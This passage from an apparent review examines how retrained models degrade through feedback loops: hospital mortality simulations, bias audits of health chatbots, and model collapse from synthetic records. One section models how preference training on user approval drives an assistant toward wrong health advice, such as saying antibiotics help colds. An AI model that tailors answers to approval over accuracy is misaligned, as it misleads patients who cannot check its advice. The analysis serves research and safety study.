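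Simulations of film recommendation also tend to treat an accepted recommendation as a good one. A balance exercise may prevent an older person from falling, but if people decline it because it is dull, a system trained on acceptance would learn to stop suggesting it. Chaney and colleagues model benefit separately from choice, but their simulated users can foresee nearly all of the benefit. People can seldom predict as accurately which exercise will lower their blood pressure.

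None of the retraining simulations described here includes dissatisfied users quitting, although such departures drive the runaway feedback loop that Hashimoto and colleagues analysed. The simulations may therefore understate the danger to badly served groups. They may also overstate it, because simulated users often accept advice that real people would ignore.

Suppose an older woman has logged 40 sessions on an exercise app, 30 of stretching and 10 of running. The app, trained mostly on younger users, now suggests running 20 times. If she accepts every suggestion, as a simulated film viewer might, stretching falls from 75 to 50 percent of her record. If she accepts only five and stretches the other 15 times, stretching stays at 75 percent. The recommender is the same in both cases, so whether her profile drifts depends on the rule the researcher chooses for how simulated users respond to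 suggestions.

Trials that assign advice at random could supply more realistic rules for how simulated users respond. PEARL, for example, recorded how many steps people took after randomly chosen messages. A simulation could use those records to estimate responses separately for men and women, and count steps instead of acceptances. But if the group that got random messages was as heavily female as the adaptive group, the rule for men would be based on far fewer people than the rule for women.

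## Simulations of hospital prediction models on real patient records

Hospital simulations need a rule for how an alarm changes a patient's care and whether the patient then lives or dies, much as simulations of film recommenders need a rule for which suggestions people accept. Two research groups used opposite rules to simulate repeated retraining on real patient records, and the models got worse in both cases.

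### When a false alarm becomes a recorded death

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) used 31,269 intensive-care records from MIMIC-IV, a research database. The records came from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and dated from 1996 to 2019. About 10 percent of the patients died. The model used 47 features, such as heart rate, blood pressure and laboratory results, to predict whether a patient would die.

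The researchers simulated a self-fulfilling prediction, in which doctors trust a false alarm of death and give comfort care instead of treatment. The next version of the model then learns from the death. For each new batch of patients, the simulation works as follows:

1. The current model flags the patients it expects to die.
2. If it flags someone who in fact survived, the program changes the recorded outcome to death with probability γ, which represents the doctors' trust in the model.
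3. All other outcomes stay as they were.
4. The program updates the model on the altered records.
5. It resets the alarm threshold to bring the false positive rate back to its target, as measured on the original training records and the altered new ones.

In the simulation by Adam and colleagues, only false alarms change the records. They argue that if the model misses a patient who will die regardless of treatment, doctors treat the patient, who still dies, so the record is correct. The simulation therefore includes no patients whom an alarm could save.

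### Why a steady AUC can hide the damage

In one experiment, the researchers used 10 percent of the records for initial training, 70 percent for updates and 20 percent for testing. The test records kept their true outcomes, so the researchers could see errors that a hospital could not. The model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. Its false positive rate started at 0.2 and kept rising over 50 updates, while the AUC barely changed.

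An invented example shows how this can happen. With normal treatment, 100 of every 1,000 patients would die. Doctors trust every alarm, retraining doesn't change the ranking of patients, and the hospital resets the threshold using only its latest records.

| Version of the model | Survivors flagged (of 900) | True false positive rate | Deaths recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 180 | 20% | 280 |
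| After one update | 324 | 36% | 424 |
| After two updates | 439 | 49% | 539 |
| After three updates | 531 | 59% | 631 |

The original model's 180 false alarms are recorded as deaths, which leaves 720 recorded survivors. The hospital then lowers the threshold to flag 20 percent of those survivors, adding 144 false alarms. The false positive rate still appears to be 20 percent, but the true rate is now (180 + 144)/900, or 36 percent. The AUC stays the same because the model still ranks patients in the same order. In the actual simulation, the original training records slowed this process.

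Some types of model did not maintain their AUC. Adam and colleagues also tested random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. With true outcomes, yearly updates produced a much better AUC than leaving the first model unchanged, but the unchanged model did better when false alarms had altered the outcomes.

A hospital that avoids the problem by never retraining its model can end up with worse predictions. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* covers six years of emergency patients and includes no feedback loop. The original model had a mean AUC of 0.875, compared with 0.893 for a model retrained every six months.

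### How updating and trust affect the loop

The false positive rate rose fastest when each update made one small adjustment using only the newest batch. Refitting the model on the past year of data alone was also among the worst methods, although earlier research had recommended it because it adapts quickly when a hospital changes its records system. Updates that included all the old data, especially the original training records, slowed the rise most.

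The model's false positive rate rose more slowly when simulated doctors followed it only 50 to 90 percent of the time and otherwise used their own judgement. Varying the doctors' own false positive rate from 1 to 20 percent made little difference.

The researchers also tried setting doctors' trust in a model to one minus its last false positive rate, so doctors follow a model with a rate of 0.3 in 70 percent of cases. This helped with XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors. It failed with random forests because their alarm threshold rose quickly during updates. The higher threshold lowered the false positive rate on the original training records, which the rule used to set trust, so the doctors trusted the model more.

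*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) examined which design choices limit this amplification, mostly assuming that every false alarm is recorded as a death. Setting the alarm threshold to maximise the F1 score, which balances catching deaths against raising false alarms, gave an initial false positive rate of 0.19. A stricter threshold with a rate of 0.09 had a slightly worse F1 score at first but led to a better AUC in later years.

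Simpler models also deteriorated more slowly under the feedback loop. With an initial false positive rate of 0.2, a neural network with four hidden layers deteriorated much faster than logistic regression because it could fit the false death labels more closely. Without the loop, the network eventually performed better than logistic regression. Standard techniques that restrict a network's flexibility substantially reduced the deterioration.

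Frequent updates did extra harm only when training discarded older records. Keeping all the old data prevented this harm because it preserved records that no model had influenced. A hospital may have decades of such records, but a health app that has adapted since its launch may have none.

### Detecting the loop and removing suspect records

To detect this feedback loop, Adam and colleagues (2020) propose comparing the share of recorded deaths that the model flagged before and after release. Suppose it flagged 60 of 100 deaths before release. If 180 false alarms then become recorded deaths, it will have flagged 240 of 280, and the share rises from 60 to 86 percent. A statistical test checks whether the rise is larger than chance would explain. The loop cannot be detected in evaluations where clinicians do not see the predictions, such as the Boston evaluation of the Epic sepsis model.

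With 100 training patients and an initial false positive rate of 0.2, the test detected the loop after only 30 new patients, but by then the rate had reached 0.456. With 1,000 training patients, it detected the loop after 20, and the rate was still 0.192. A loop can therefore do much damage even when it is detected early, particularly if the model had little original data. The test can also flag a real improvement as a loop, such as when new patients' deaths are easier to predict.

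The researchers then tried removing suspect records before each update. They compared each method with an ideal correction that removed exactly the false deaths. Dropping every flagged patient came closest to this ideal. Randomly dropping enough recorded deaths to offset the unexpected increase did nearly as well. Dropping the flagged patients the model was least confident about did worse than random removal, although these should have been the most likely errors if the model was well calibrated.

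Dropping all flagged patients removes every altered record, because the simulation alters no others. It also removes genuine deaths, but with a false positive rate of 20 percent and a death rate of 10 percent, false deaths can outnumber genuine ones. This cannot fully explain why the method did best, because it also did best with an initial false positive rate of 5 percent. Adam and colleagues found that it improved the AUC even without a feedback loop, so some of its advantage does not come from correcting the loop.

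Dropping every flagged patient from a model's training data could create representation bias. The Epic model's false alarms fell mostly on older patients, so the method would remove far more older people than younger ones from its training data. Adam and colleagues did not examine which patients the method removed from their data.

In 2022, Adam and colleagues compared dropping all flagged patients with more elaborate methods. Some of these tried to identify false labels by measuring how each record affected the model's accuracy on clean data. False labels were hard to identify this way because the loop's errors follow the model's predictions instead of occurring at random. On loan records, these methods did no better than chance. Dropping all flagged patients again worked best on the hospital data.

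Another method, Hausman rescaling, changes how the model fits recorded deaths. It assumes that

recorded risk = α + (1 − α) × true risk

where α is the chance that a survivor appears in the records as a death. If α is 0.2 and the true risk is 30 percent, the recorded risk is 44 percent, so the model can fit the records without raising its estimate of the true risk above 30 percent. Adam and colleagues recommend this method because it is cheap and worked fairly well on the hospital data. However, it treats all survivors as equally likely to have a false label, while in their simulation only flagged survivors can.

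### When a correct alarm prevents the death

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, made the opposite assumption. They used about 130,000 critical-care admissions from Beth Israel Deaconess and five Mount Sinai facilities in New York. In their main scenario, a correct prediction of death prompts care that saves the patient. The hospital then records a survivor who had the signs of someone likely to die.

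The key setting is the effective intervention rate, the share of correct alarms that lead clinicians to act and prevent the outcome. The researchers divided the records into ten periods. They trained a model on one period, applied it to the next, changed the outcomes of some correctly flagged patients from death to survival, and retrained. The changed outcomes stayed in the data. After each update, they reset the threshold to catch 90 percent of deaths.

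The table shows the results for the Boston data after one retraining. The percentages in the last column are calculated from the rounded values.

| Measure | No influence on outcomes | 5% of correct alarms effective | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.74 | 10% |
| Specificity | 0.44 | 0.27 | 39% |

If 900 of every 1,000 patients would survive, this fall in specificity raises false alarms from 504 to 657. Performance then stabilised after two or three rounds of retraining. Averaged over all rounds, specificity was 0.60 when alarms had no influence on outcomes, 0.48 when 5 percent of correct alarms were effective and 0.41 when half were. The effect therefore looks more dramatic after the first retraining than it does on average.

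*Annals of Internal Medicine* published the study in October 2023. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), the published version reports that one retraining cut specificity by 9 to 39 percent. The preprint's drop in specificity from 0.44 to 0.27 is at the top of that range, so it should not be treated as typical.

The fall is also surprisingly large for so few altered records. Among 1,000 patients with a death rate of 10 percent, a model that catches 90 of the 100 deaths would prevent four or five. The simulation also included neglect, in which 1 percent of the patients whom the model correctly rated as safe die because they receive too little attention. At a specificity of 0.44, neglect adds about four deaths per 1,000 patients, nearly as many as the alarms prevent. The baseline is described as a model with no real-world impact,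 which implies that it excluded neglect. If so, the comparison does not isolate the effect of successful prevention.

Vaid and colleagues criticise earlier work on feedback loops for assuming unrealistic neglect and rigid obedience to wrong predictions. The criticism is fair for the most extreme results from Adam and colleagues, but they also simulated doctors who followed the model only half the time.

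### Why the errors go in opposite directions

Suppose 100 patients have identical records, 40 of them would die with usual care, and the model flags all 100. If the flags lead to care that prevents some of those 40 deaths, the next model learns to underestimate risk, as Vaid and colleagues found their retrained models tended to do. If false alarms lead to deaths among the other 60, the next model learns to overestimate risk.

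| Doctors' response | Deaths recorded | Risk the next model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Usual care for everyone | 40 | 40% |
| Withdraw treatment from 50, usual care for the rest | 70 | 70% |
| Extra care for everyone, which prevents half the deaths | 20 | 20% |
| Withdraw treatment from 25, extra care for the rest | 40 | 40% |

In the last row, 15 people die who would have lived, but 15 others are saved, so the total number of deaths does not change. Neither the overall death rate nor the model's average prediction would reveal the harm. If doctors withdrew treatment mostly from one group of patients, the harm would show only in separate results for that group.

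Both studies report more false alarms, even though their models' predicted risks are wrong in opposite directions. In Adam and colleagues' study, survivors are recorded as deaths, so the model learns to flag more people like them. In Vaid and colleagues' study, patients with dangerous signs are recorded as survivors. This makes it harder for the model to separate the two groups, so it must flag more people to keep catching 90 percent of deaths. If the hospital had left the threshold unchanged, the lower predicted risks would probably have led the model to miss patients instead.

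The detection test from Adam and colleagues looks for a rise in the share of deaths that the model flagged, but preventing flagged deaths lowers that share. If a model flags 60 of 100 patients who would otherwise die, and care saves 30 of those 60, the model has flagged 30 of the 70 who die, and the share falls from 60 to 43 percent. A hospital that looked only for a rise would miss this feedback loop.

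A health app could create either error, depending on whether it withdraws support from people predicted to quit or offers them more. The hospital percentages do not apply to apps, because an app's advice has different effects. An app can also randomise messages, as PEARL did. Adam and colleagues reject random decisions for hospitals because clinicians might lose trust in a model that treated similar patients differently.

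### Damage to models for other outcomes

An effective alarm can also affect a model that predicts something else. Vaid and colleagues first simulated the use of a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, and then trained a new model to predict death. If an alarm from the kidney model prevented an injury, the simulation also prevented any death within 72 hours of that injury.

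The Mount Sinai training data contained 1,074 deaths, of which 404 followed a kidney injury within that time. When 5 percent of correct kidney alarms were effective, 18 deaths became survivals, and the new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58. When half were effective, 185 deaths became survivals and specificity fell to 0.54, but the AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83.

The new model tended to overestimate the risk of death, although removing deaths from its training data should have made it underestimate that risk. The simple account of the two directions therefore does not explain every result. Neglect or the methods of fitting and recalibrating the model may have contributed, but the preprint's main text does not isolate the cause.

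Another simulation used the two models together. When clinicians acted on one prediction, the patient's condition changed and the other prediction no longer applied. At the highest intervention rate, 75 percent, the share of predictions that were both correct and still valid fell from 0.45 to 0.33 for kidney injury and from 0.49 to 0.35 for death. The models were not retrained in this simulation. The decline suggests that hospitals should refresh predictions after treatment, not that the models had learned anything wrong.

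Vaid and colleagues tried two changes to the training data, either adding a feature that recorded whether clinicians had acted on a prediction or removing the patients for whom clinicians had done so. When the same model was retrained, these changes mostly restored the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the share of alarms that are correct as the model detects more deaths, but they did not restore specificity. For the later model, which also predicted death, the changes helped to varying degrees at low intervention rates and made no noticeable difference at high ones.

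Removing flagged patients worked less well here than it had for Adam and colleagues. One likely reason is that neglect alters the outcomes of patients the model did not flag, and those errors stay in the data. Models relied too heavily on the added feature and performed worse on new patients.

### Estimates from a working ward

A hospital can replace some of these assumptions with observations. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied CHARTwatch, a model that has predicted deterioration on medical wards at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians had already expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34, so full trust in the model is a poor assumption for these wards.

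The researchers judged that an effective intervention rate of about 10 percent best matched CHARTwatch. In their simulations at that rate, each retraining reduced AUC by less than 2 percent, though the losses accumulated. This is much milder than Vaid and colleagues' result for a rate of 5 percent. The two studies differ in patients, outcomes and simulation methods, so their results do not give a general estimate of the damage. But the Toronto estimate is more relevant to a ward like this one, because observations of its clinicians informed the simulation settings.

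Colacci and colleagues also tried removing patients from the training data if they had an alert but did not deteriorate, since the alert might have led to care that prevented it. They report that this may help. It could also make the model overestimate risk, because most of these alerts may have been false alarms. If 30 of 100 flagged patients deteriorate and the hospital drops the other 70, every flagged patient left in the training data deteriorated. AUC alone might not reveal the overestimate.

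A model can appear to get worse even without retraining. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, added simulated treatments to the records of an existing hospital model. As the treatments became more frequent and effective, they prevented more of the outcomes the model had correctly predicted, so those predictions were counted as errors. The measured AUC fell, although the model was as good as before.

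They propose a correction. The share of alarms that would have been correct without the model's influence is

P(D | A) − CE / P(A)

where P(D | A) is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, P(A) is the share of all patients flagged, and CE is the change that the model causes in the overall outcome rate. Suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 patients, 80 of whom would deteriorate without its help, and care prevents 40 of those cases. The observed share is 40/200, or 20 percent. CE is −0.04, so the corrected share is 0.20 + 0.04/0.20, or 40 percent, which is the true value.

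The correction recovered the true performance in simulations, but it requires a good estimate of the treatment's effect. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that no test can prove that researchers have accounted for every reason some patients receive treatment and others do not. They also explain that a model with treatment added as an ordinary feature may associate treatment with higher risk, even when it prevents the outcome, because sicker patients receive more treatment.

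### Whether some patients lose more than others

Neither paper by Adam and colleagues reports how the effects of retraining differed by patients' sex, ethnicity or income. The main text of Vaid and colleagues' preprint and the CHARTwatch results don't report this either. These studies are therefore evidence that feedback can degrade a model, but not that it makes the model increasingly unfair.

The 2020 paper comes closest by comparing different years. A random forest that the researchers never updated tended to have a lower AUC in years with a higher ratio of women to men (correlation −0.61). This does not show that the model was worse for women, because other things also changed from year to year. The result also cannot be used to assess a feedback loop, because the model never learned from new data.

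A feedback loop could widen a gap between patient groups. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each have a true death rate of 10 percent, but the model's false positive rate is 10 percent in one group and 30 percent in the other. If every false alarm leads to a death, the hospital records 190 deaths in the first group and 370 in the second. A model retrained on these records would learn a difference in risk that the earlier model helped to create. Researchers could test for this by running the existing simulations and reporting the results separately for each group.

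Two recent studies of model updates look at groups. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), which found that predictions changed more for some sociodemographic groups after repeated retraining. These changes are not necessarily errors, and neither study establishes that a feedback loop caused them.

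Siddappa and colleagues simulated adding laboratory results to a model that predicts hospital admission from the emergency department, using 78,475 visits to one hospital and 100,000 to another. Each model put the 20 percent of patients with the highest scores on an alert list. The new model's list included more of the admitted patients overall, but fewer of those who had no laboratory results three hours after arrival. It included 4.2 percent of this group at one hospital and 4.9 percent at the other, compared with 18.8 and 22.6 percent after ordinary retraining.

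The loss affected every group the researchers checked. At one hospital it was proportionally largest for patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes, whose rate fell from 6.3 to 0.7 percent. At the other it was largest for Black patients, whose rate fell from 14.9 to 1.6 percent. They were also the least likely to have had tests. Yet the model's predicted risks for untested patients became more accurate on average, so anyone who checked only calibration would have seen an improvement.

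Setting separate alert thresholds for patients with and without laboratory results almost fully restored the overall rates for untested patients. At the first hospital, however, the list still caught only 11.7 percent of untested Black patients who needed admission, compared with 14.2 percent after ordinary retraining. The study simulated a single update and did not let the alerts affect care. If patients who drop off the list also receive fewer tests, the next update would have even less information about them. Measuring how much the gap grows would require simulating that step too.

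## Experiments on language models that give health advice or write medical records

A chat assistant gives health advice directly to the person who asks, whereas a hospital model's score reaches the patient through a clinician. In July 2026, OpenAI opened Health in ChatGPT to adults in the United States, who can connect their medical records and Apple Health data to the assistant. OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions every week, up from the 230 million that its *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reported in January.

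### What the training policy blocks and what it leaves open

OpenAI's rule against training its foundation models on connected medical records also covers Apple Health data and any conversation that uses either, regardless of the user's training setting. This blocks the most direct feedback loop, in which advice changes a person's sleep or activity and the next model learns from the resulting records. Other health conversations follow the user's training setting, so someone who asks about knee pain without connecting records or Apple Health data may contribute to training. OpenAI lists information that users provide or generate among the training data for its GPT-5 models.

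The January version excluded every conversation in a separate Health space from training. That rule did not cover the more than 70 percent of health conversations that people with access had elsewhere in ChatGPT. The current rule covers conversations anywhere in ChatGPT, but only those that use connected data.

There are good privacy reasons not to train on conversations with people who have connected their medical records, but leaving these conversations out could cause representation bias. If people with several illnesses are the most likely to connect their records, their conversations will be scarce in the training data.

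A feedback loop can also form without retraining. ChatGPT can create memories from health conversations, though not directly from connected records, and use them in later answers. Suppose it wrongly attributes a woman's knee pain to arthritis and advises her not to run. It saves the arthritis as a memory, she stops running, and her tracker then records no runs, so later exercise plans leave running out. She can correct the mistake or delete the memory, but she has to notice the mistake first. This is an individual loop in Pagan and colleagues' classification, and it can harm her even if no future model is trained on her data.

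The policy covers only OpenAI's own training. If a hospital uses AI to draft visit notes, those drafts can enter patients' records, and another developer may later train on them.

### Changing only the patient's identity

Researchers can test an assistant for bias by describing the same patient several times, changing only a detail such as race or income, and comparing the advice. Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) did this with nine models in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*. They used a tenth model to write 500 emergency cases, and two doctors checked 200 of them. Each case had one version without social details and 23 that described the patient as, for example, Black, unhoused, transgender or high-income. For each version, the models rated the urgency, chose tests, decided whether to admit the patient and judged whether the patient needed a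 mental health assessment.

Recommendations for mental health assessments varied most. Differences across the four questions affected Black, unhoused and LGBTQIA+ patients, among others. For GPT-4o, the preprint gives the increase in mental health recommendations for unhoused patients as both 73.3 percent and 0.840 points on a yes-or-no question. These figures conflict if yes counts as 1 and no as 0, because a rise of 0.840 would then be more than sixfold. The effect is large either way, but its size is unclear. Differences in urgency were much smaller, and were significant in only two of the nine models.

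*Nature Medicine* published a larger version in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, it used 1,000 cases and 32 patient backgrounds and generated more than 1.7 million answers. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that some LGBTQIA+ groups got recommendations for mental health assessments six to seven times as often as other groups, and that high-income patients got more recommendations for advanced imaging than low- or middle-income patients.

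Differences in advice can be justified. Homelessness can affect whether it is safe to send a patient home, so a doctor might reasonably admit an unhoused patient sooner. Recommending a mental health assessment because of a patient's sexual orientation seems harder to justify when the clinical details are identical.

Such advice could start a feedback loop. Groups that get more assessments will have more recorded depression even if they are no more depressed than others, and a model later trained on those records could treat the difference as real. These results show how a loop might start, but Omar and colleagues did not retrain any models to test whether one would.

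Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases and 32 patient labels. GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o and seemed worse on several measures.

### Tests from 2026 that found little or no bias

In January 2026, researchers tested the early version of ChatGPT Health on 60 cases, each in 16 versions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) reports no significant effect of race or gender. In cases that needed a doctor within 48 hours, the advice was not urgent enough in 19 of 112 answers for Black patients and 16 of 112 for patients whose race the prompts did not mention.

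That result is weak evidence of fairness. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of too little urgency in the two groups, was 1.96, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.51 to 7.53. The data are therefore compatible with Black patients having anywhere from about half to more than seven times the other group's odds of this error. The comparison between women and men gave the same odds ratio and confidence interval.

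In the same test, the advice was not urgent enough in 52 percent of emergencies, but that figure comes from only two scenarios. The system made this error in 28 of 32 answers about an asthma attack and 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. It never made this error in 128 answers about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta.

Young and Matthews (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* In November, they tested 17 models, some with several settings, on 56 pain cases. Each case appeared with eight patient identities, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. One set of prompts stated race and sex directly. The other used the patient's name to suggest them, though some of those prompts also contained pronouns. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10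 and chose whether to offer an opioid.

None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man was significant after correction for the number of tests across the study. On the 50 cases written by a clinician, the largest difference in pain ratings was 0.17 points. A less strict correction within each model left six significant differences, all favoring Black patients. For example, one configuration of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to White men.

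The results for opioids were less conclusive. In nine of the 238 comparisons on the same 50 cases, the experiment could not rule out a difference of more than 10 percentage points in how often models offered an opioid. The commercial models were also fairly small, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the results may not apply to the strongest assistants.

The choice of model mattered much more than the patient's identity. For White men, the share of answers that recommended a high opioid dose ranged from 6 to 93 percent across models. Running Gemma 3 12B through a different service at higher numerical precision raised its share by about 25 percentage points. An update to an assistant could therefore change its advice for everyone by more than the gap between patient groups that an auditor was looking for, so a test of one version does not show how the next will behave.

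### Why the tests disagree

The studies probably disagree partly because researchers changed different details about patients. Young and Matthews cite a triage audit by Jarrett and colleagues in which homelessness, psychiatric history and substance use led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance did not. Omar and colleagues tested many kinds of label, whereas Young and Matthews tested only race and sex.

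The amount of clinical evidence may also affect how much models rely on a patient's identity. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* describes a test in which Siddharth Vohra, a master's student, asked models about medical images without providing the images. In 18 percent of cases, the models invented a diagnosis based on age, gender and race. When asked about a missing chest X-ray, GPT-5 named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, for roughly 77 percent of young Black patients. The pain cases included symptoms and vital signs, which may have made the models less likely to guess based on identity.

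Models also give different answers when nothing in the prompt has changed. Young and Matthews cite work by Bellibatlu and colleagues in which one clinical AI agent changed its action in 8.7 percent of repeated runs. In another cited audit, swapping the patient's gender changed 9.9 to 43.8 percent of triage answers, depending on the model. Some of the lower figures may be mostly this random variation. It has less effect on average differences over hundreds of cases, like those that Omar and colleagues measured.

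The choice of names can also distort the results of a bias test. The Gemma model rated pain slightly higher for every other group than for White men, but nearly all of the gap came from one of the two White male names, Greg Baker. With Todd Walsh as the comparison, the average difference fell from 0.133 points to 0.010. If a test had used only Greg Baker, the effect of that one name could have been mistaken for a bias against White men.

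Differences in study design cannot explain every conflict between findings. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* reports that Qwen, one of three Chinese models tested, suggested that women needed less pain medication than men. Young and Matthews found no significant sex difference in the newer Qwen models they tested. The models may have improved, or the tasks may have differed too much to compare.

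### Learning from users' approval

Developers often train assistants on people's preferences. People compare two answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and further training makes the assistant more likely to give the kind of answer people prefer. But people can prefer an answer because it agrees with a false belief they hold. They also judge it within seconds, while a missed illness may take months to become obvious.

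This can cause label bias, because approval is a less accurate measure of the quality of advice for people who have no doctor to correct a mistake. They may rate a wrong answer highly and never learn that it was wrong.

Suppose people with colds ask whether antibiotics will help, and 70 percent prefer an answer that wrongly says yes. In a standard form of preference training, each round multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by

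(p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

where p is the share of people who prefer the wrong answer and β sets how strongly training holds the assistant to its previous behavior. If β is 0.5, the odds rise about 5.4-fold per round. An assistant that starts out wrong 10 percent of the time is wrong 38 percent of the time after one round, 77 percent after two and 95 percent after three. People's preferences stay the same throughout. The error grows because each round starts from the latest version of the assistant.

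Expert ratings can reverse this. If half the comparisons come from doctors, and 90 percent of them prefer the correct answer, the overall preference for the wrong one falls to 40 percent. One round of training then cuts the error from 10 percent to about 5. OpenAI said in January that more than 260 physicians had given feedback on model outputs over 600,000 times. It did not say in that announcement or the one in July whether it also trains on users' ratings of health answers, or how much weight it would give them.

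The ChatGPT Health test provides related evidence that what a user says can sway the advice. Some prompts included an "anchoring" statement meant to bias the assistant's judgement. In borderline cases, the advice shifted in 13.3 percent of answers with such a statement and 3.3 percent without one. The researchers did not train the assistant, so the test does not show that learning from approval caused the effect.

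### Four generations of synthetic records

AI-written text can also distort training data when nobody rates it. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, studied model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy that can occur when models are trained on other models' output. They trained a model on real records and used it to generate synthetic ones. They then reset the model to its original state, trained it only on the synthetic records, and generated a new set. They repeated this until they had four generations of models beyond the one trained on real records.

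The largest text experiment used GPT-2, an early language model, trained on 216,307 chest X-ray reports. Over successive generations, the number of different words in the model's reports fell from 12,078 to about 200. In a sample of reports from the last generation, masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared, while common findings such as pneumonia remained.

The way the software chose words probably contributed to this loss. It used a temperature of 0.7, which makes unlikely words even rarer. If a finding should appear in 10 percent of reports, and the model learns its training data perfectly, this setting alone would reduce it to 4.2 percent in the first synthetic set, 1.1 percent in the second and 0.2 percent in the third. The software also discarded the least likely words at each step, which could remove the finding even sooner. Once a finding is missing from the whole training set,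 a model that learns only from that set is unlikely to produce it again.

A model can collapse even as its vocabulary grows. He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a newer and larger model, on 1,000 records of patients with the eye disease glaucoma. Its vocabulary more than tripled, from 11,195 to 37,456 words, but many of the new words were irrelevant, and terms for diagnosing types of glaucoma became 78.5 percent less frequent.

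### False reassurance and missing women

Another experiment used 9,781 real chest X-rays. Every generation of the model used the same images, but generations after the first learned from synthetic reports. The share of reports that were unique fell from 96.2 to 0.9 percent. The rate of false reassurance, in which a report gives the all-clear despite a dangerous finding, rose from 13.3 to 40.3 percent. Average detection of five serious findings fell from about 80 percent to 8 percent.

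The paper reports both a fall from 82 to 30 percent and a rise from 34.2 to 95.2 percent in the detection of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The share of reports classed as normal in the last generation was also 95.2 percent, so the higher figure may include reports that mention a collapsed lung only to rule it out. The overall decline is clear, but the exact numbers for this condition are not reliable.

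The drift towards middle-aged men occurred in an experiment on generating X-ray images, which was separate from the text experiment. He and colleagues trained an image generator on 5,534 real X-rays and then on its own output. The share of images that appeared to show men rose from 53 to 70 percent, and the apparent ages clustered around 60. These figures are estimates because a generated X-ray has no real patient whose sex or age could be checked.

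This is a direct example of bias amplification. A diagnostic model trained on the final images would have fewer examples of women and of younger and older adults. He and colleagues did not test whether such a model makes more errors for those groups.

### What doctors had to rewrite

Two doctors then edited 100 AI-written discharge summaries until they were acceptable for clinical use. The summaries covered 25 patients, with one summary per patient from each of four model generations, and the doctors did not know which generation had produced which summary. In this test, generation 1 was trained on real summaries.

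| Generation | Text that needed changing | AI text that doctors kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.8% | 59.1% |
| 2 | 65.4% | 47.7% |
| 3 and 4 | 87.6% on average | under 22% |

The starting model was poor. Doctors changed more than half of its text, even though it was trained on real records. Stronger models might deteriorate more slowly, but this experiment did not test any.

The doctors in the test were asked to correct the summaries, and they rewrote most of the worst ones. The results therefore do not establish He and colleagues' claim that human review will fail in practice because busy clinicians may overlook errors in fluent text. If a hospital stored such corrected versions, the next model would learn from much better text than it did in the experiment. The danger is greater where clinicians approve drafts without reading them closely.

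### Do real records prevent collapse?

The main objection to these experiments is that after the first round, each generation of models learned only from synthetic text or images. Real medical archives also contain decades of human-written notes, and AI drafts usually describe real patients. A survey cited by He and colleagues found that 31.5 percent of US hospitals had deployed generative AI in clinical work. That figure does not measure how many notes AI wrote, but it suggests that fully synthetic archives are a long way off.

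He and colleagues addressed part of this objection by adding new samples of real records in every generation. The text experiments used GPT-2 and 5,000 X-ray reports per round. The table gives the model's perplexity after four generations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the words of real reports, so lower is better. A model trained only on real reports scored about 5.4. The last column comes from the image experiment and shows how far the age distribution had moved from that of the real patients.

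| Real share of training data | Perplexity on real reports | Age shift in generated X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 211.5 | 10.3 years |
| 25% | 8.2 | 10.5 years |
| 50% | 6.8 | 8.6 years |
| 75% | 6.2 | 7.6 years |

Using even 25 percent real data prevented most of the rise in perplexity, but it did not restore variety. The model's reports contained only 43 different words, compared with 62 when all the data were synthetic. A model can therefore remain fairly good at predicting real reports while writing very repetitive ones.

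With images, by contrast, including a quarter real X-rays did nothing to correct the shift in ages, and even three quarters left most of it in place. The sex ratio recovered better, at 52.6 percent male with half real images, but He and colleagues report that the results varied with the mix, and no single proportion of real data protected everything they measured.

They also tried generating more synthetic data, increasing the number of reports fivefold by the last generation. Perplexity rose to 346.6, compared with 211.5 for the smaller dataset, which they interpret as evidence that more synthetic data speeds up collapse. But the smaller dataset's result had a standard deviation of 209, so the difference may be due to chance. The experiment provides no evidence that more synthetic data helps. In the image version, 74.2 percent of the X-rays appeared male whether or not the dataset grew.

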